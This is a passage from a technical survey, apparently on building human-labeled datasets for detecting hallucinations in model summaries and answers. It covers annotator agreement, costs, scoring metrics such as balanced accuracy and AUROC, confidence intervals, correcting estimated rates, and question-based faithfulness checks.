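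Chen and colleagues first collected two votes on each sentence in the first third of TRIVIA+. If the two differed, they collected two more, and if fewer than three of the four agreed, another two. This saves money by collecting extra votes only for the hard cases, but if the first two people agree on a wrong label, it gets no further votes. At 89% accuracy, that would happen to about one in nine of the sentences where the first two votes matched.

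For the remaining two-thirds, Chen and colleagues dropped several weak annotators and took three votes on every item. They found the weak annotators with the Dawid–Skene model, a method from 1979 for estimating how reliable each person is when nobody knows the right answers. It works roughly like this:

1. Take the majority vote on each item as a first guess at its true label.
2. Compare each annotator's votes with these guesses to estimate how often that person makes each kind of mistake.
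3. Guess the true labels again, giving more weight to reliable annotators.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guesses stop changing.

In step 3, the probability that an item's true label is *k* is

P(k | votes) ∝ p(k) × π₁(v₁ | k) × π₂(v₂ | k) × …

Here p(k) is the overall share of items with label *k*, and πⱼ(vⱼ | k) is the probability that annotator *j* votes vⱼ when the true label is *k*.

For example, suppose 26% of claims are unsupported. Annotator A flags 90% of them, while B and C each flag only half. All three wrongly flag 5% of supported claims. If A flags a claim and B and C don't, the weight for "unsupported" is 0.26 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.059, and the weight for "supported" is 0.74 × 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.033. The claim therefore has about a 64% chance of being unsupported, even though the majority voted "supported".

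Chen and colleagues used the model only to decide which annotators to drop, and settled the labels by majority vote. The model assumes that annotators make mistakes independently, which is a weakness for this task. If most annotators miss the same hard-to-spot errors, the model may treat their shared label as correct and rate the one careful annotator as unreliable.

### Settling disagreements

Metropolitansky and Larson used the majority label as the final label for 81% of the DiverseSumm+ claims. For the other 19%, they used the label of the author who had served as the fifth annotator. They did this when the evidence lay outside the articles the recruited annotators had seen, when there was no majority, or when they judged that the annotators had missed evidence or misapplied the instructions.

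The missing articles explain most of this. About 13% of all claims needed articles that only the author had. That leaves around 6%, or some 35 claims, where the author decided between people with the same evidence or overruled them. That is not many, but the dataset has only about 145 unsupported claims, and the author also helped develop VeriTrail. There is no sign that this favored VeriTrail. Still, it would be better to have someone outside the project settle such cases before anyone runs a detector, and to report scores separately for the other 81% of claims.

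Metropolitansky and Larson checked their labels against the original DiverseSumm dataset, whose annotators had validated some answers and summary sentences. They found 79 claims that followed from this validated material, and they had labeled 78 of these as supported. This is good evidence that they rarely labeled supported claims as unsupported. The check doesn't measure how often they labeled unsupported claims as supported, because every claim in it should have been supported.

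Annotators can also settle disagreements by discussing them. The FaithBench annotators discussed their differences in a second round, which raised agreement considerably. Bao and colleagues encouraged them to keep their labels if they were confident, since otherwise the most persuasive person may decide the labels.

Tanaka and colleagues showed each of their six annotators how the others had voted and told them they didn't need to agree. On the yes/no question of whether a sentence was faithful, Fleiss' kappa, a form of kappa for several annotators, was 0.51 with this step and 0.39 on other summaries that annotators labeled without it.

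Tanaka and colleagues labeled a sentence unfaithful if at least two of its six annotators objected and most of those who objected chose the same type of error. They set the bar this low because annotators easily overlook errors. The rule left 188 of 1,938 sentences without a label, and in 149 of those only one person had objected. Some of these objections must be false alarms, and others must be real errors that the other five people missed. Leaving the sentences unlabeled avoids guessing, but it also removes some of the hardest cases from the benchmark.

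### Measuring agreement

Metropolitansky and Larson report agreement as Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

For simple categories, Dₒ is the share of vote pairs on the same claim that differ. Claims with more votes count for more. Dₑ is the share that would differ if the pairs were drawn at random from all the votes in the dataset. As with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement. Unlike Fleiss' kappa in its usual form, alpha doesn't need the same number of votes on every claim.

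Here are three imaginary annotators judging four claims from the Goldsmith summary. Annotator C wants an explicit statement that Goldsmith won.

| Claim | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson steps down next year | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Goldsmith won the primary | Supported | Supported | Unsupported |
| Goldsmith took 70% of the vote | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| There was a recount | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported |

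Each claim has three pairs of votes, and two of the 12 pairs differ, so Dₒ is 2/12, or 0.167. Of the 12 votes, eight are "supported" and four "unsupported", so two votes drawn at random differ with probability (2 × 8 × 4) / (12 × 11) = 0.485. Alpha is 1 − 0.167/0.485, or about 0.66.

If we replace the recount with a claim that all three annotators call supported, ten of the 12 pairs still agree, but there are now 11 "supported" votes and one "unsupported". Dₑ falls to (2 × 11 × 1) / (12 × 11) = 0.167, the same as Dₒ, and alpha drops to 0. Alpha therefore tends to be lower when a generator makes few errors, even if the annotators are just as careful.

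In DiverseSumm+, alpha was 0.49 across the five annotators. It was 0.68 for the 56% of claims where nobody was uncertain and 0.38 for the rest. The two groups may contain different shares of unsupported claims, which would by itself affect alpha, but the gap is large enough to suggest that people know fairly well which claims are difficult. AmbiFC, an earlier fact-checking dataset with passages of at most 20 sentences, also recorded uncertainty and had a similar gap, with 0.55 for the certain cases and 0.21 for the uncertain ones.

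Krippendorff's rule of thumb is that data with an alpha below 0.667 is too unreliable even for tentative conclusions. DiverseSumm+ as a whole falls below this threshold. However, alpha measures how well individual votes agree, and a final label based on several votes is usually more reliable than any one of them.

Agreement figures for different datasets are hard to compare, because researchers collect and report them differently.

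| Dataset | Votes per item | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|
| DiverseSumm+ | 5 per claim | Alpha 0.49 |
| TRIVIA+ | 2 to 6 per sentence, later 3 | Fleiss' kappa 0.46 |
| RAGTruth | 2 per response, sometimes a third review | 91.8% for responses, 78.8% for spans |
| FaithBench | 2 or 3 per summary, then discussion | Alpha 0.58 to 0.75 |

Annotator agreement looks higher in FaithBench than in DiverseSumm+ partly because it was measured after the annotators discussed their labels. It also depends on how Bao and colleagues grouped the labels. Alpha was 0.748 when they included only the clear cases, "consistent" and "unwanted", 0.679 when they counted "benign" as consistent, and 0.58 when they added "questionable" as a third category.

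The RAGTruth percentages include agreement by chance. About 43% of RAGTruth's responses contain a hallucination, so two people who each flagged 43% of responses at random would agree 51% of the time. Correcting for chance turns 91.8% agreement into a kappa of about 0.83, which is still high. The sources were fairly easy, though, because the questions were about everyday life and came with only three short passages each.

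The lower figure for spans isn't surprising, because two people can find the same error and mark different words. In one RAGTruth example, the source recommends weeks 20 to 32 of pregnancy for good ultrasound pictures and weeks 24 to 30 for the best ones. The response recommends weeks 20 to 32 "for the best pictures". The annotators marked the whole phrase, from "between 20 and 32 weeks" onward, but someone else might mark only the word "best".

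### Hiring people who have read the book

Few people will read a novel just to check a summary of it. For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) therefore hired 14 people who had already read recent novels and other books for pleasure. Most of the 26 books were from 2023 or 2024, so the models that summarized them were less likely to have seen them in training. For each book, a reader judged the claims in five summaries, written by models including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The work took about 11 hours per book and paid $200.

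Almost all of the 3,158 claims in FABLES have a label from only one reader. Kim and colleagues found a second reader for only two books, covering 115 claims. The two readers agreed on 91.3% of them, with a kappa of 0.62. The raw agreement is nearly the same as in RAGTruth, but the kappa is much lower because most claims in FABLES are faithful, so readers would often agree by chance.

Kim and colleagues also checked whether each reader labeled claims consistently. They found 46 claims in readers' first summaries that had an equivalent in their last summaries, and the labels matched every time. So the readers weren't guessing, but a reader who misremembers the plot will also give matching labels. The readers could search the text, though Kim and colleagues didn't expect them to reread the book for most claims.

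Their quotes are also of limited use to anyone who hasn't read the book. In an analysis of the unfaithful claims, the quotes covered all of the reader's reasoning only 52% of the time. One reader said an accurate citation for a claim about an author's style would be the whole book.

### Reusing old labels

For FABLES+, Metropolitansky and Larson generated new summaries of 22 of these books with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, because the original dataset lacked some of the intermediate outputs they needed. The new summaries contained 734 claims. To avoid labeling all of them from scratch, they had GPT-4o check whether each claim followed from something the original readers had labeled faithful, or from the readers' own quotes and comments. They reviewed every match by hand and kept only the clear ones. This gave them "faithful" labels for 48% of the claims, and they annotated the rest themselves.

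This kind of matching can add only faithful labels, because a claim that follows from a supported claim is also supported, while one that follows from an unsupported claim may or may not be. For example, "Goldsmith won the primary after a recount" is unsupported, but it entails "Goldsmith won the primary", which is supported.

Any mistake in the matching therefore labels an unsupported claim as faithful, never the reverse. The same is true of mistakes in the original labels, most of which rest on a single reader. In the finished dataset, about 103 claims (14%) are unsupported. All of them are among the roughly 380 claims that the researchers annotated themselves, where the rate is about 27%. If only 5% of the matched labels were wrong, another 18 unsupported claims would be labeled as faithful. Nobody has measured the actual error rate, and Metropolitansky and Larson give no agreement figure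 for the claims they labeled. Having a second reader check about 50 of the matched claims would have given a rough estimate of the error rate.

### What it costs

Metropolitansky and Larson spent $1,350 annotating DiverseSumm+, or $2.41 a claim. Each claim got four votes, so a vote cost about 60 cents. Each vote took roughly two minutes. The total presumably excludes the time of the author who also labeled everything. At that price, five votes on each of 1,000 claims would cost about $3,000.

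Annotating FABLES cost $5,200, or $1.65 a claim. This looks cheap partly because most claims were labeled by only one person, and annotators weren't paid for the time they had spent reading the books. The VeriTrail paper also lists $1.65 as the cost of human annotation for FABLES+, but that figure comes from the original FABLES and doesn't cover the newer labels.

### Errors that long sources hide

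When a source is long, annotators may mark a supported claim as unsupported because they missed the passage that supports it. This would have happened in DiverseSumm+ if nobody had looked beyond the nine or ten articles given to the recruited annotators. A tired annotator may also accept an unfaithful claim that sounds right because they didn't find the passage that contradicts it. In FABLES, half of the unfaithful claims that Kim and colleagues analyzed needed indirect reasoning to refute, so a keyword search wouldn't have been enough.

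Annotators may have missed some hallucinations in TRIVIA+ when the sources were long. The labeled hallucination rate fell from 40.0% for sources under 1,000 characters to 36.6% for medium ones and 27.8% for those over 5,000. One would expect the rate to rise instead, because generators should make more errors with long sources.

However, the sources also came from different datasets. Half of the answers based on DROP, a set of reading-comprehension questions that require counting and arithmetic, were unfaithful, compared with 14% of those based on Covid-19 research papers. If the difficult DROP questions mostly came with short passages, that alone could produce the pattern. Comparing short and long sources within each dataset would help separate the two explanations. A better test would give new annotators much more time to label a sample of the long items.

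Software can help annotators search the source. The FaithBench tool highlighted the source sentences closest in meaning to whatever span of the summary the annotator selected. This is useful when the summary paraphrases heavily, but annotators may overlook a relevant sentence that the tool didn't highlight.

### Letting a model suggest labels

People can check a model's labels faster than they can label outputs from scratch, and several dataset builders have worked this way. For HalluRAG, a question-answering dataset described in *LUMINA* (2025), GPT-4o assigned the labels and people verified them. ANAH, a dataset in English and Chinese, was labeled in much the same way with GPT-4.

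People who see a model's suggested labels may anchor on them, meaning that they stay close to the first answer they see. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested crowdworkers who saw such suggestions during subjective annotation tasks, and warns that people may confirm a suggestion because it is plausible. Faithfulness labels seem at least as vulnerable, since the most important errors are the ones that sound right. Anchoring would also distort comparisons between detectors. If GPT-4o suggested the labels and people accepted some of its mistakes, a GPT-4o judge that repeated those mistakes would be scored as correct.

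FABLES+ has a mild form of this problem. The same version of GPT-4o proposed the matches and ran VeriTrail in the main experiments. Manual review should have caught most bad matches, but any that got through are likely to involve claims that GPT-4o tends to accept. The strongest competing method used the same model, so the overlap probably matters more for comparisons with detectors built on other models.

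Models can also detect things that people miss. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators labeled what short texts reveal about the speaker, and saw the model's answer only after giving their own. An expert then reviewed the disagreements, and the model was right in several of them. For example, annotators had overlooked "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as a sign that the speaker was a vegetarian.

The same order would suit faithfulness labels. People vote first, then a model flags claims it would label differently and quotes the source passage that supports its label. The annotators can change their votes, but the researchers keep both versions so anyone can see how much the model changed the labels. Errors that both the people and the model missed will remain, so the researchers have reason to recheck some of the cases where they agreed.

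### Keeping the votes

Metropolitansky and Larson reviewed the claims their annotators disagreed on and found that some disagreements came from mistakes and others from reasonable differences in reading the claim or the evidence. More training can reduce the mistakes, but it can't resolve cases where two labels are defensible.

In an example from Tanaka and colleagues, an article said that a boy's story was trending on Weibo, which it described as the Chinese version of Twitter. A summary called the site WeChat, a different Chinese service. Two annotators labeled this as invented information, two as a bad paraphrase and two as faithful. Their labels may have depended on whether they knew that WeChat and Weibo are separate services.

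When a dataset gives only a final label, a claim that splits five annotators three to two looks the same as one on which they all agreed. Metropolitansky and Larson suggest publishing the distribution of votes alongside the final label in future datasets, and Tanaka and colleagues released every annotator's votes. Publishing the votes takes almost no extra work once they have been collected, and it lets other researchers apply a stricter voting rule or set aside contested claims without hiring annotators again.

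## Scoring a detector against human labels

Once the human labels are final, researchers can count how often a detector's output matches them. Different formulas produce very different scores from the same counts, and two reasonable formulas can rank the same detectors differently.

### The confusion matrix

If human annotators label 140 of 1,000 claims unsupported and the other 860 supported, the base rate of unsupported claims is 14%, the same as in FABLES+. A detector flags some of these claims as unsupported and passes the rest. Combining its decisions with the human labels sorts the claims into four groups, known as the confusion matrix.

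The table compares three detectors. One passes every claim. The other two, "strict" and "lenient", have the recalls that Metropolitansky and Larson published for two settings of VeriTrail on FABLES+. VeriTrail checks a claim in several rounds. The strict setting stops and flags the claim after one unsupported verdict, and the lenient setting after three in a row.

| Group | Passes everything | Strict | Lenient |
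|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported and flagged (true positive, TP) | 0 | 121 | 99 |
| Unsupported but passed (false negative, FN) | 140 | 19 | 41 |
| Supported but flagged (false positive, FP) | 0 | 148 | 31 |
| Supported and passed (true negative, TN) | 860 | 712 | 829 |

"Positive" here means unsupported. Some papers use it for correct or supported outputs, which swaps the groups, so readers should check before comparing numbers.

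The usual scores all come from these counts:

- Recall on unsupported claims = TP / (TP + FN). Medical statisticians call this sensitivity.
- Recall on supported claims = TN / (TN + FP), or specificity.
- Precision on flagged claims = TP / (TP + FP).
- Precision on passed claims = TN / (TN + FN).
- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / all claims.
- F1 on unsupported claims = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), the harmonic mean of that class's precision and recall. For supported claims, TN replaces TP.
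- Macro F1 = the average of the two F1 scores.
- Balanced accuracy = the average of the two recalls.

| Score | Passes everything | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 83.3% | 92.8% |
| Recall, unsupported | 0% | 86.5% | 70.8% |
| Recall, supported | 100% | 82.8% | 96.4% |
| Precision, flagged | undefined | 45.0% | 76.2% |
| Precision, passed | 86.0% | 97.4% | 95.3% |
| F1, unsupported | 0% | 59.2% | 73.3% |
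| F1, supported | 92.5% | 89.5% | 95.8% |
| Macro F1 | 46.2% | 74.3% | 84.6% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50.0% | 84.6% | 83.6% |

Accuracy is a poor guide here. The detector that passes everything is more accurate than the strict one, although it never finds a hallucination.

### Why macro F1 and balanced accuracy disagree

The lenient detector scores ten points higher on macro F1 and one point lower on balanced accuracy. The strict detector catches 22 more unsupported claims but raises 117 more false alarms, or about five per extra catch. Balanced accuracy divides each kind of error by the size of its class. With 860 supported claims and 140 unsupported ones, a missed hallucination lowers the score as much as about six false alarms, so the strict detector scores slightly higher. Macro F1 penalizes its false alarms more heavily because they bring its precision on flagged claims below 50%.

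Macro F1 also changes with the base rate. If half the claims were unsupported and the recalls stayed the same, precision on flagged claims would rise to 83% for the strict detector and 95% for the lenient one. The strict detector would then score higher on macro F1 too, 84.6% to 83.3%, while balanced accuracy would not change for either detector.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for this reason that researchers should choose judges by balanced accuracy. In one of their examples, 8.3% of items were violations. One judge correctly labeled 76% of the violations and 85% of the other items, while a second correctly labeled 57% and 92%. The second judge had the higher macro F1 (0.71 versus 0.68) but the lower balanced accuracy (0.75 versus 0.81).

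Their argument concerns judges that compare how often different models misbehave. If the true rates of two models differ by Δx, the rates a judge reports will differ by

Δy = (recall on positives + recall on negatives − 1) × Δx

The term in brackets is Youden's J, which equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. A judge with a higher J shrinks the true difference less. In 100,000 simulated contests, choosing the judge with the highest balanced accuracy identified the best judge for ranking models 75% of the time, compared with 71% for macro F1 and 62% for F1. The simulation drew the judges' recalls at random from the whole range, so many judges were far worse than any a researcher would consider. Balanced accuracy's advantage may be smaller among good judges.

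The argument applies less well to someone who has to read the flags. More than half of the strict detector's flags are false alarms, so an editor using it might soon stop checking them. A hospital might accept the false alarms to catch 22 more errors. Papers should at least report both recalls and the base rate, since readers can calculate every other score in the table from those three numbers.

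### Thresholds and AUROC

When a detector gives each claim a suspicion score, a lower threshold catches more hallucinations and raises more false alarms. The ROC curve plots recall on unsupported claims against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold, and AUROC is the area under that curve. It also has a direct interpretation:

AUROC = P(u > s) + ½ P(u = s)

Here u is the suspicion score of a randomly chosen unsupported claim and s is the score of a randomly chosen supported one. AUROC is 0.5 for a detector that scores claims at random and 1 for a detector that scores every unsupported claim above every supported one. It doesn't depend on the base rate or on a choice of threshold, but a user has to pick a threshold, and two detectors with the same AUROC can perform very differently at the chosen threshold.

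AUROC is also misleading for judges that answer only yes or no. If such a judge has recalls r and q on the two classes, the formula reduces to rq + ½[r(1 − q) + (1 − r)q] = (r + q)/2, which is balanced accuracy. On TRIVIA+, Chen and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.766 for a Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge and 0.795 for SelfCheckGPT, a detector that scores how consistent several sampled answers are. The judge's figure reflects a single operating point, while SelfCheckGPT's covers a range of thresholds. Adding even one threshold can raise the AUROC. The strict and lenient detectors have AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.84 separately, but if we treat them as two thresholds of one detector, the curve through both points has an area of 0.89.

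The area under the precision-recall curve can instead overrate a judge that gives only yes/no verdicts. By this measure, the same judge scores 0.742 and SelfCheckGPT 0.617. The 0.742 matches the area obtained by joining the judge's single point to the ends of the graph with straight lines. One of those lines has precision rising to 100% as recall falls, but yes/no verdicts provide no evidence of that rise. It is better to get a graded score from the judge. Metropolitansky and Larson sampled three verdicts per claim and used the share that were "Fully Supported", though this allows only four different scores.

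A threshold that maximizes F1 may be useless in practice. Chen and colleagues chose thresholds this way, and on RAGTruth's question-answering data SelfCheckGPT with GPT-4-mini had 94% recall but only 21% precision. These figures and its 36% accuracy imply that it flagged about 80% of answers, although only about 18% contained hallucinations. For a weak detector, flagging nearly everything is often the easiest way to raise F1 on the unsupported class.

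Researchers also need to choose the threshold on labeled data that they don't use for the final score. Otherwise the threshold will partly fit chance features of the test set, and the score will be higher than the detector would get on new text. Chen and colleagues tuned on the test set because hallucination rates differed between their validation and test sets, and they acknowledge that their results may be optimistic. Choosing the threshold by balanced accuracy on the validation set would have mostly avoided that problem, since the best threshold for balanced accuracy doesn't depend on the hallucination rate.

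For each competing method, Metropolitansky and Larson also reported the configuration that did best on the data used for scoring. For AlignScore, they tried 75 combinations of threshold and number of text chunks. The best threshold was 0.6 on the book summaries and 0.9 on the news answers, so a user who chose the threshold on one dataset and applied it to the other would have gotten lower scores than those published. This tuning helped VeriTrail's competitors, so it doesn't explain VeriTrail's lead.

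The split should keep all claims about one document on the same side. If the dataset is too small to divide, researchers can choose the threshold on most of the documents, test on the rest, and repeat with different test documents until every document has been used for testing.

### Inconclusive verdicts

Some detectors can return a verdict of "inconclusive". Metropolitansky and Larson dropped every claim that received this verdict from any method, which removed 4% of FABLES+ and 8% of DiverseSumm+. Dropping the same claims for all methods keeps the comparison fair, but probably makes the test easier, because those claims are likely to be harder than average. They also counted all inconclusive verdicts as right, then all as wrong, and the scores barely changed.

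A detector's score can depend on how its inconclusive verdicts are counted. Suppose a detector is inconclusive on 40 of 1,000 claims, and 14 of those 40 are unsupported. Counting all 40 as right rather than wrong raises accuracy by four points and recall on unsupported claims by ten. In most applications someone would have to look at an inconclusive claim, so it is natural to count it as flagged. Researchers should also report how often each detector was inconclusive, because otherwise a detector can improve its score by not judging difficult claims.

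### Confidence intervals when claims share a document

If claims were independent, the standard error of a recall p measured on n claims would be √(p(1 − p)/n). For the strict detector's recall on unsupported claims, n is the 140 unsupported claims, not all 1,000 claims. The standard error is 2.9 points, which gives a 95% interval of about ±5.7 points.

But claims about the same book aren't independent. A confusing plot or an unreliable narrator can make a detector fail on many of them at once. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which add a term for every pair of items in the same group:

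SE(clustered) = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

The sum runs over all ordered pairs i ≠ j from the same document. The score sᵢ is 1 if the detector got item i right and 0 otherwise, and s̄ is the average score. Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one on DROP, where many questions share a passage, but only 10% larger on RACE-H, another reading test.

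The design effect is a simpler formula for planning a study. *GYROval* (2026) gives it as 1 + ρ(n̄ − 1), where n̄ is the average number of items per group and ρ is the correlation between items in the same group. Grouping multiplies the standard error by the square root of the design effect.

Suppose the 1,000 claims come from 30 documents and ρ is 0.1. Each document then has about 29 supported claims and fewer than five unsupported ones. The interval for the strict detector's recall on supported claims nearly doubles, from ±2.5 to ±4.9 points. The interval for its recall on unsupported claims widens only from ±5.7 to ±6.6 points, because each document has so few of them.

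Macro F1 has no such simple formula, but a cluster bootstrap, available in the software library *evalci* (2026), works for any score. It draws whole documents at random with replacement, keeps all their claims, and recomputes the score. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. The bootstrap needs a reasonable number of documents. *GYROval* cites a standard minimum of about 50 groups for clustered standard errors, which tend to be too small with fewer groups. FABLES+ has 22 books and DiverseSumm+ has 20 questions, so either the bootstrap or clustered standard errors may give intervals that are too narrow. For small datasets, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) suggests a Bayesian model that represents the groups explicitly.

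With so few books, the strict setting's one-point lead over the lenient setting in balanced accuracy means very little. The published recalls imply that, after exclusions, the strict setting caught 83 of 96 unsupported claims and the lenient setting caught 68. If the lenient setting had caught two more, the two would have tied. On a subset of six books, the strict setting caught 26 of 31 and the lenient setting caught 25, but the lenient setting's balanced accuracy was seven points higher.

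When two detectors label the same claims, researchers should compute the interval for the difference directly. If their results have correlation c,

SE(difference) = √( SE₁² + SE₂² − 2c × SE₁ × SE₂ )

Detectors usually find the same claims hard, so c is positive and the comparison is more precise than the two separate intervals suggest.

### Correcting an estimated hallucination rate

People often use a detector to estimate how frequently a generator hallucinates, and report the share of claims it flags. Let π be the true rate, r the recall on unsupported claims and q the recall on supported ones. The expected share of flagged claims is

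p = rπ + (1 − q)(1 − π)

For the strict detector this is 0.865 × 0.14 + 0.172 × 0.86 = 0.269, so it would give a rate of 27% when the true rate is 14%. The lenient detector would give 13%, which is nearly right only because its misses and false alarms happen to roughly cancel at this base rate.

Solving the equation for π gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978:

π = (p + q − 1) / (r + q − 1)

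For the strict detector, the formula gives (0.269 − 0.172) / 0.693 = 0.14. This must match the known rate, because the recalls and the flag rate come from the same claims. The formula is useful for new outputs that nobody has labeled. If the strict detector flagged 20% of a new model's claims, the estimated true rate would be (0.20 − 0.172) / 0.693, or 4%. A drop in the flag rate from 27% to 20% would then mean that the true rate had fallen by more than two-thirds.

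Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that this correction still works when the new data have a different base rate, provided the two recalls stay the same. A simpler correction adds the change in the flag rate to the human-labeled rate. In the last example, it would give 14% − 7% = 7%, well above the 4% that the recalls imply.

The recalls are themselves estimates, and their uncertainty carries over into the result. With m₁ unsupported and m₀ supported claims in the labeled data, and n new claims, the standard error is approximately

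√( p(1 − p)/n + π² r(1 − r)/m₁ + (1 − π)² q(1 − q)/m₀ ) / (r + q − 1)

With the 1,000 labeled claims from the example and 10,000 new ones, the strict detector gives an estimate of 14% ± 3.6 points and the lenient one gives 14% ± 2.4 points. The lenient detector is better for this estimate despite its lower balanced accuracy, because most claims are supported and so errors on supported claims matter most. Clustering would widen both intervals.

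If people labeled 1,000 randomly chosen new claims instead, they could estimate the rate to within ±2.2 points without any detector. Lee and colleagues derive when correcting a judge works better than using the same number of labels directly on the new outputs. At a 14% rate, the judge would need about 91% recall on both classes, even with unlimited unlabeled data. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a set of human preferences between model answers, was good enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark. The correction is therefore most useful when labels already exist and new ones would be expensive.

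### When the correction fails

The most serious problem is that recalls measured on one kind of output may not hold for another. On DiverseSumm+, VeriTrail's strict setting passed only 76.2% of supported claims, and its lenient setting caught only 55.9% of unsupported ones. Correcting the DiverseSumm+ flag rates with the recalls from FABLES+ would give estimates of 34% and 20% for the share of unsupported claims, compared with 26% in the human labels.

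Comparing two generators is even riskier. Suppose 14% of each generator's claims are unsupported, but one writes more clearly, so the strict detector passes 87.8% of its supported claims and only 82.8% of the other's. Their flag rates will differ by 4.3 points. Correcting both rates with the same recalls divides this difference by 0.693, so the corrected rates differ by 6.2 points even though the true rates are equal.

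Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that a judge's accuracy differed between two models answering biology questions. With Mistral Large as the judge, Youden's J was 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on those from Gemma 3 12B, and the confidence interval for the lower figure included zero. Using one model's calibration for both produced a confident estimate of the difference between them in the wrong direction. In Fiedler's simulations, when J differed enough between the two models, the corrected comparison was worse than the raw one.

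Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each generator before sharing any calibration. If labels are available for every generator, he finds that PPI++ is usually more stable. It starts from each generator's human-labeled rate and adjusts it using the detector's flags on the unlabeled outputs. The adjustment matters less when the detector is poor. The labeled and unlabeled outputs must have the same base rate.

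If the strict detector flagged less than 17.2% of claims, the formula would return a negative rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such estimates to zero, but the true rate may still be above zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that flagged nothing in one set of production conversations and had a recall of roughly 20%. With recall that low, the absence of flags gave almost no information about how many errors there were. The recall was also measured over patterns of error rather than individual turns of conversation, so it could not properly correct a per-turn rate. Correcting a response-level hallucination rate with claim-level recalls has the same problem.

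A small calibration set can make the correction overshoot. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), the difference between two conditions was 11.3 points according to an automatic scorer and 7.0 according to the main rater. The corrected estimate was 3.2, almost as far below the rater's figure as the scorer's had been above it. The paper's uncertainty calculation does not assume that recall is exactly 100% just because the scorer missed nothing in a small sample.

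### Scoring against labels from a language model

All these scores assume that the labels are right. Chen and colleagues tested what happens when they aren't, by scoring the same detectors on TRIVIA+ against the human labels and four noisier versions:

- Model labels: a language model judged each answer, using the same prompt as the zero-shot judge.
- Dissenting worker: wherever a randomly chosen annotator had disagreed with the final label, that annotator's label replaced it.
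- Dissenting label: minority votes replaced some final labels at random.
- Random flips: some final labels changed at random.

The table gives F1 on hallucinated answers. All three judges used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The few-shot judge's prompt added three misclassified examples, and an automatic tool then rewrote that prompt for the optimized judge. The fine-tuned detector was a Mistral-7B model.

| Labels used for scoring | SelfCheckGPT (Claude) | Zero-shot judge | Few-shot judge | Optimized judge | Fine-tuned detector |
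|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.675 | 0.694 | 0.692 | 0.670 | 0.663 |
| Model | 0.763 | not reported | 0.929 | 0.912 | 0.708 |
| Dissenting worker | 0.678 | 0.680 | 0.682 | 0.664 | 0.664 |
| Dissenting label | 0.644 | 0.651 | 0.636 | 0.622 | 0.612 |
| Random flips | 0.611 | 0.609 | 0.613 | 0.607 | 0.620 |

All five detectors score within about three points of each other against human labels. Scored against the model's labels instead, the few-shot judge rises from 0.692 to 0.929 and seems to beat the fine-tuned detector by 22 points.

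The few-shot judge's agreement with the model's labels was mostly agreement with a near-copy of itself. Chen and colleagues give 15% as the noise level for all four versions, but they also report that the model's labels were only 74.9% accurate, so about 25% were wrong. The zero-shot judge had the same accuracy, which suggests that the labels were its own verdicts. The few-shot judge matched 93% of these labels but only 73.8% of the human ones. If the 74.9% and 73.8% figures refer to the same answers, the few-shot judge's verdict and the model's label were both wrong on about 22% of them.

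SelfCheckGPT and the fine-tuned detector also had higher F1 when scored against the zero-shot judge's labels instead of human labels, although accuracy fell from 75.7% to 74.7% for SelfCheckGPT and from 72.7% to 68.5% for the fine-tuned detector. F1 probably rose because the judge flagged more answers than people did, and F1 on the unsupported class tends to rise when that class is larger. The judge's published precision and recall imply that it flagged about 47% of answers, while people flagged about 35%.

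Random flips lowered every detector's score. If 15% of labels flip, a detector with true accuracy a will have a measured accuracy of about 0.85a + 0.15(1 − a). This predicts 67.4% for the zero-shot judge, whose measured accuracy was 66.4%. The dissenting-worker labels hardly changed F1, while the dissenting-label version lowered it by three to six points. Human mistakes in the test labels therefore lowered detectors' scores somewhat or left them about the same, whereas a model's mistakes made similar detectors look much better.

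Chen and colleagues also put the noise in the training labels and scored the detectors against clean human labels. The fine-tuned detector's F1 fell from 0.663 to between 0.631 and 0.643. The few-shot judge lost less than a point, probably because it used only three labeled examples. The optimized judge did slightly better with both kinds of annotator noise and about a point worse with random label flips.

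According to the paper's introduction, realistic noise, which is concentrated on particular items, hurts detection significantly. The training results don't show that it hurts more than random noise. The fine-tuned detector had its lowest F1 when trained on randomly flipped labels. Among the noisy training sets, the one with the model's labels gave the highest F1, even though it contained the most errors. The test set has only 645 answers, so differences of two or three points could be due to chance. The training results are weak evidence against training a detector on a model's labels, but the test-label results are a strong reason not to score a detector against them.

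## Detection with trained models that compare output and source

A detector can be a model trained to read the source and a piece of the output and score how well the source supports that piece. Most of these models have between 100 million and 8 billion parameters, so they are much smaller than the models they usually check and take much less compute to run.

### Questions first, then entailment

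QAGS and FEQA, both from 2020, checked a summary by asking questions about it:

1. One model picks names and phrases from the summary and writes questions that they answer.
2. Another model answers the same questions from the source.
3. The system compares the answers and lowers the score for each mismatch.

For the made-up Goldsmith summary, the question "Who is the current mayor?" gets the answer "Zac Goldsmith" from the summary and "Boris Johnson" from the source. The recount is harder to catch because one model has to generate a question about it and the other has to detect that the source has no answer. QuestEval (2021) also generates questions from the source to check whether the summary left out important content.

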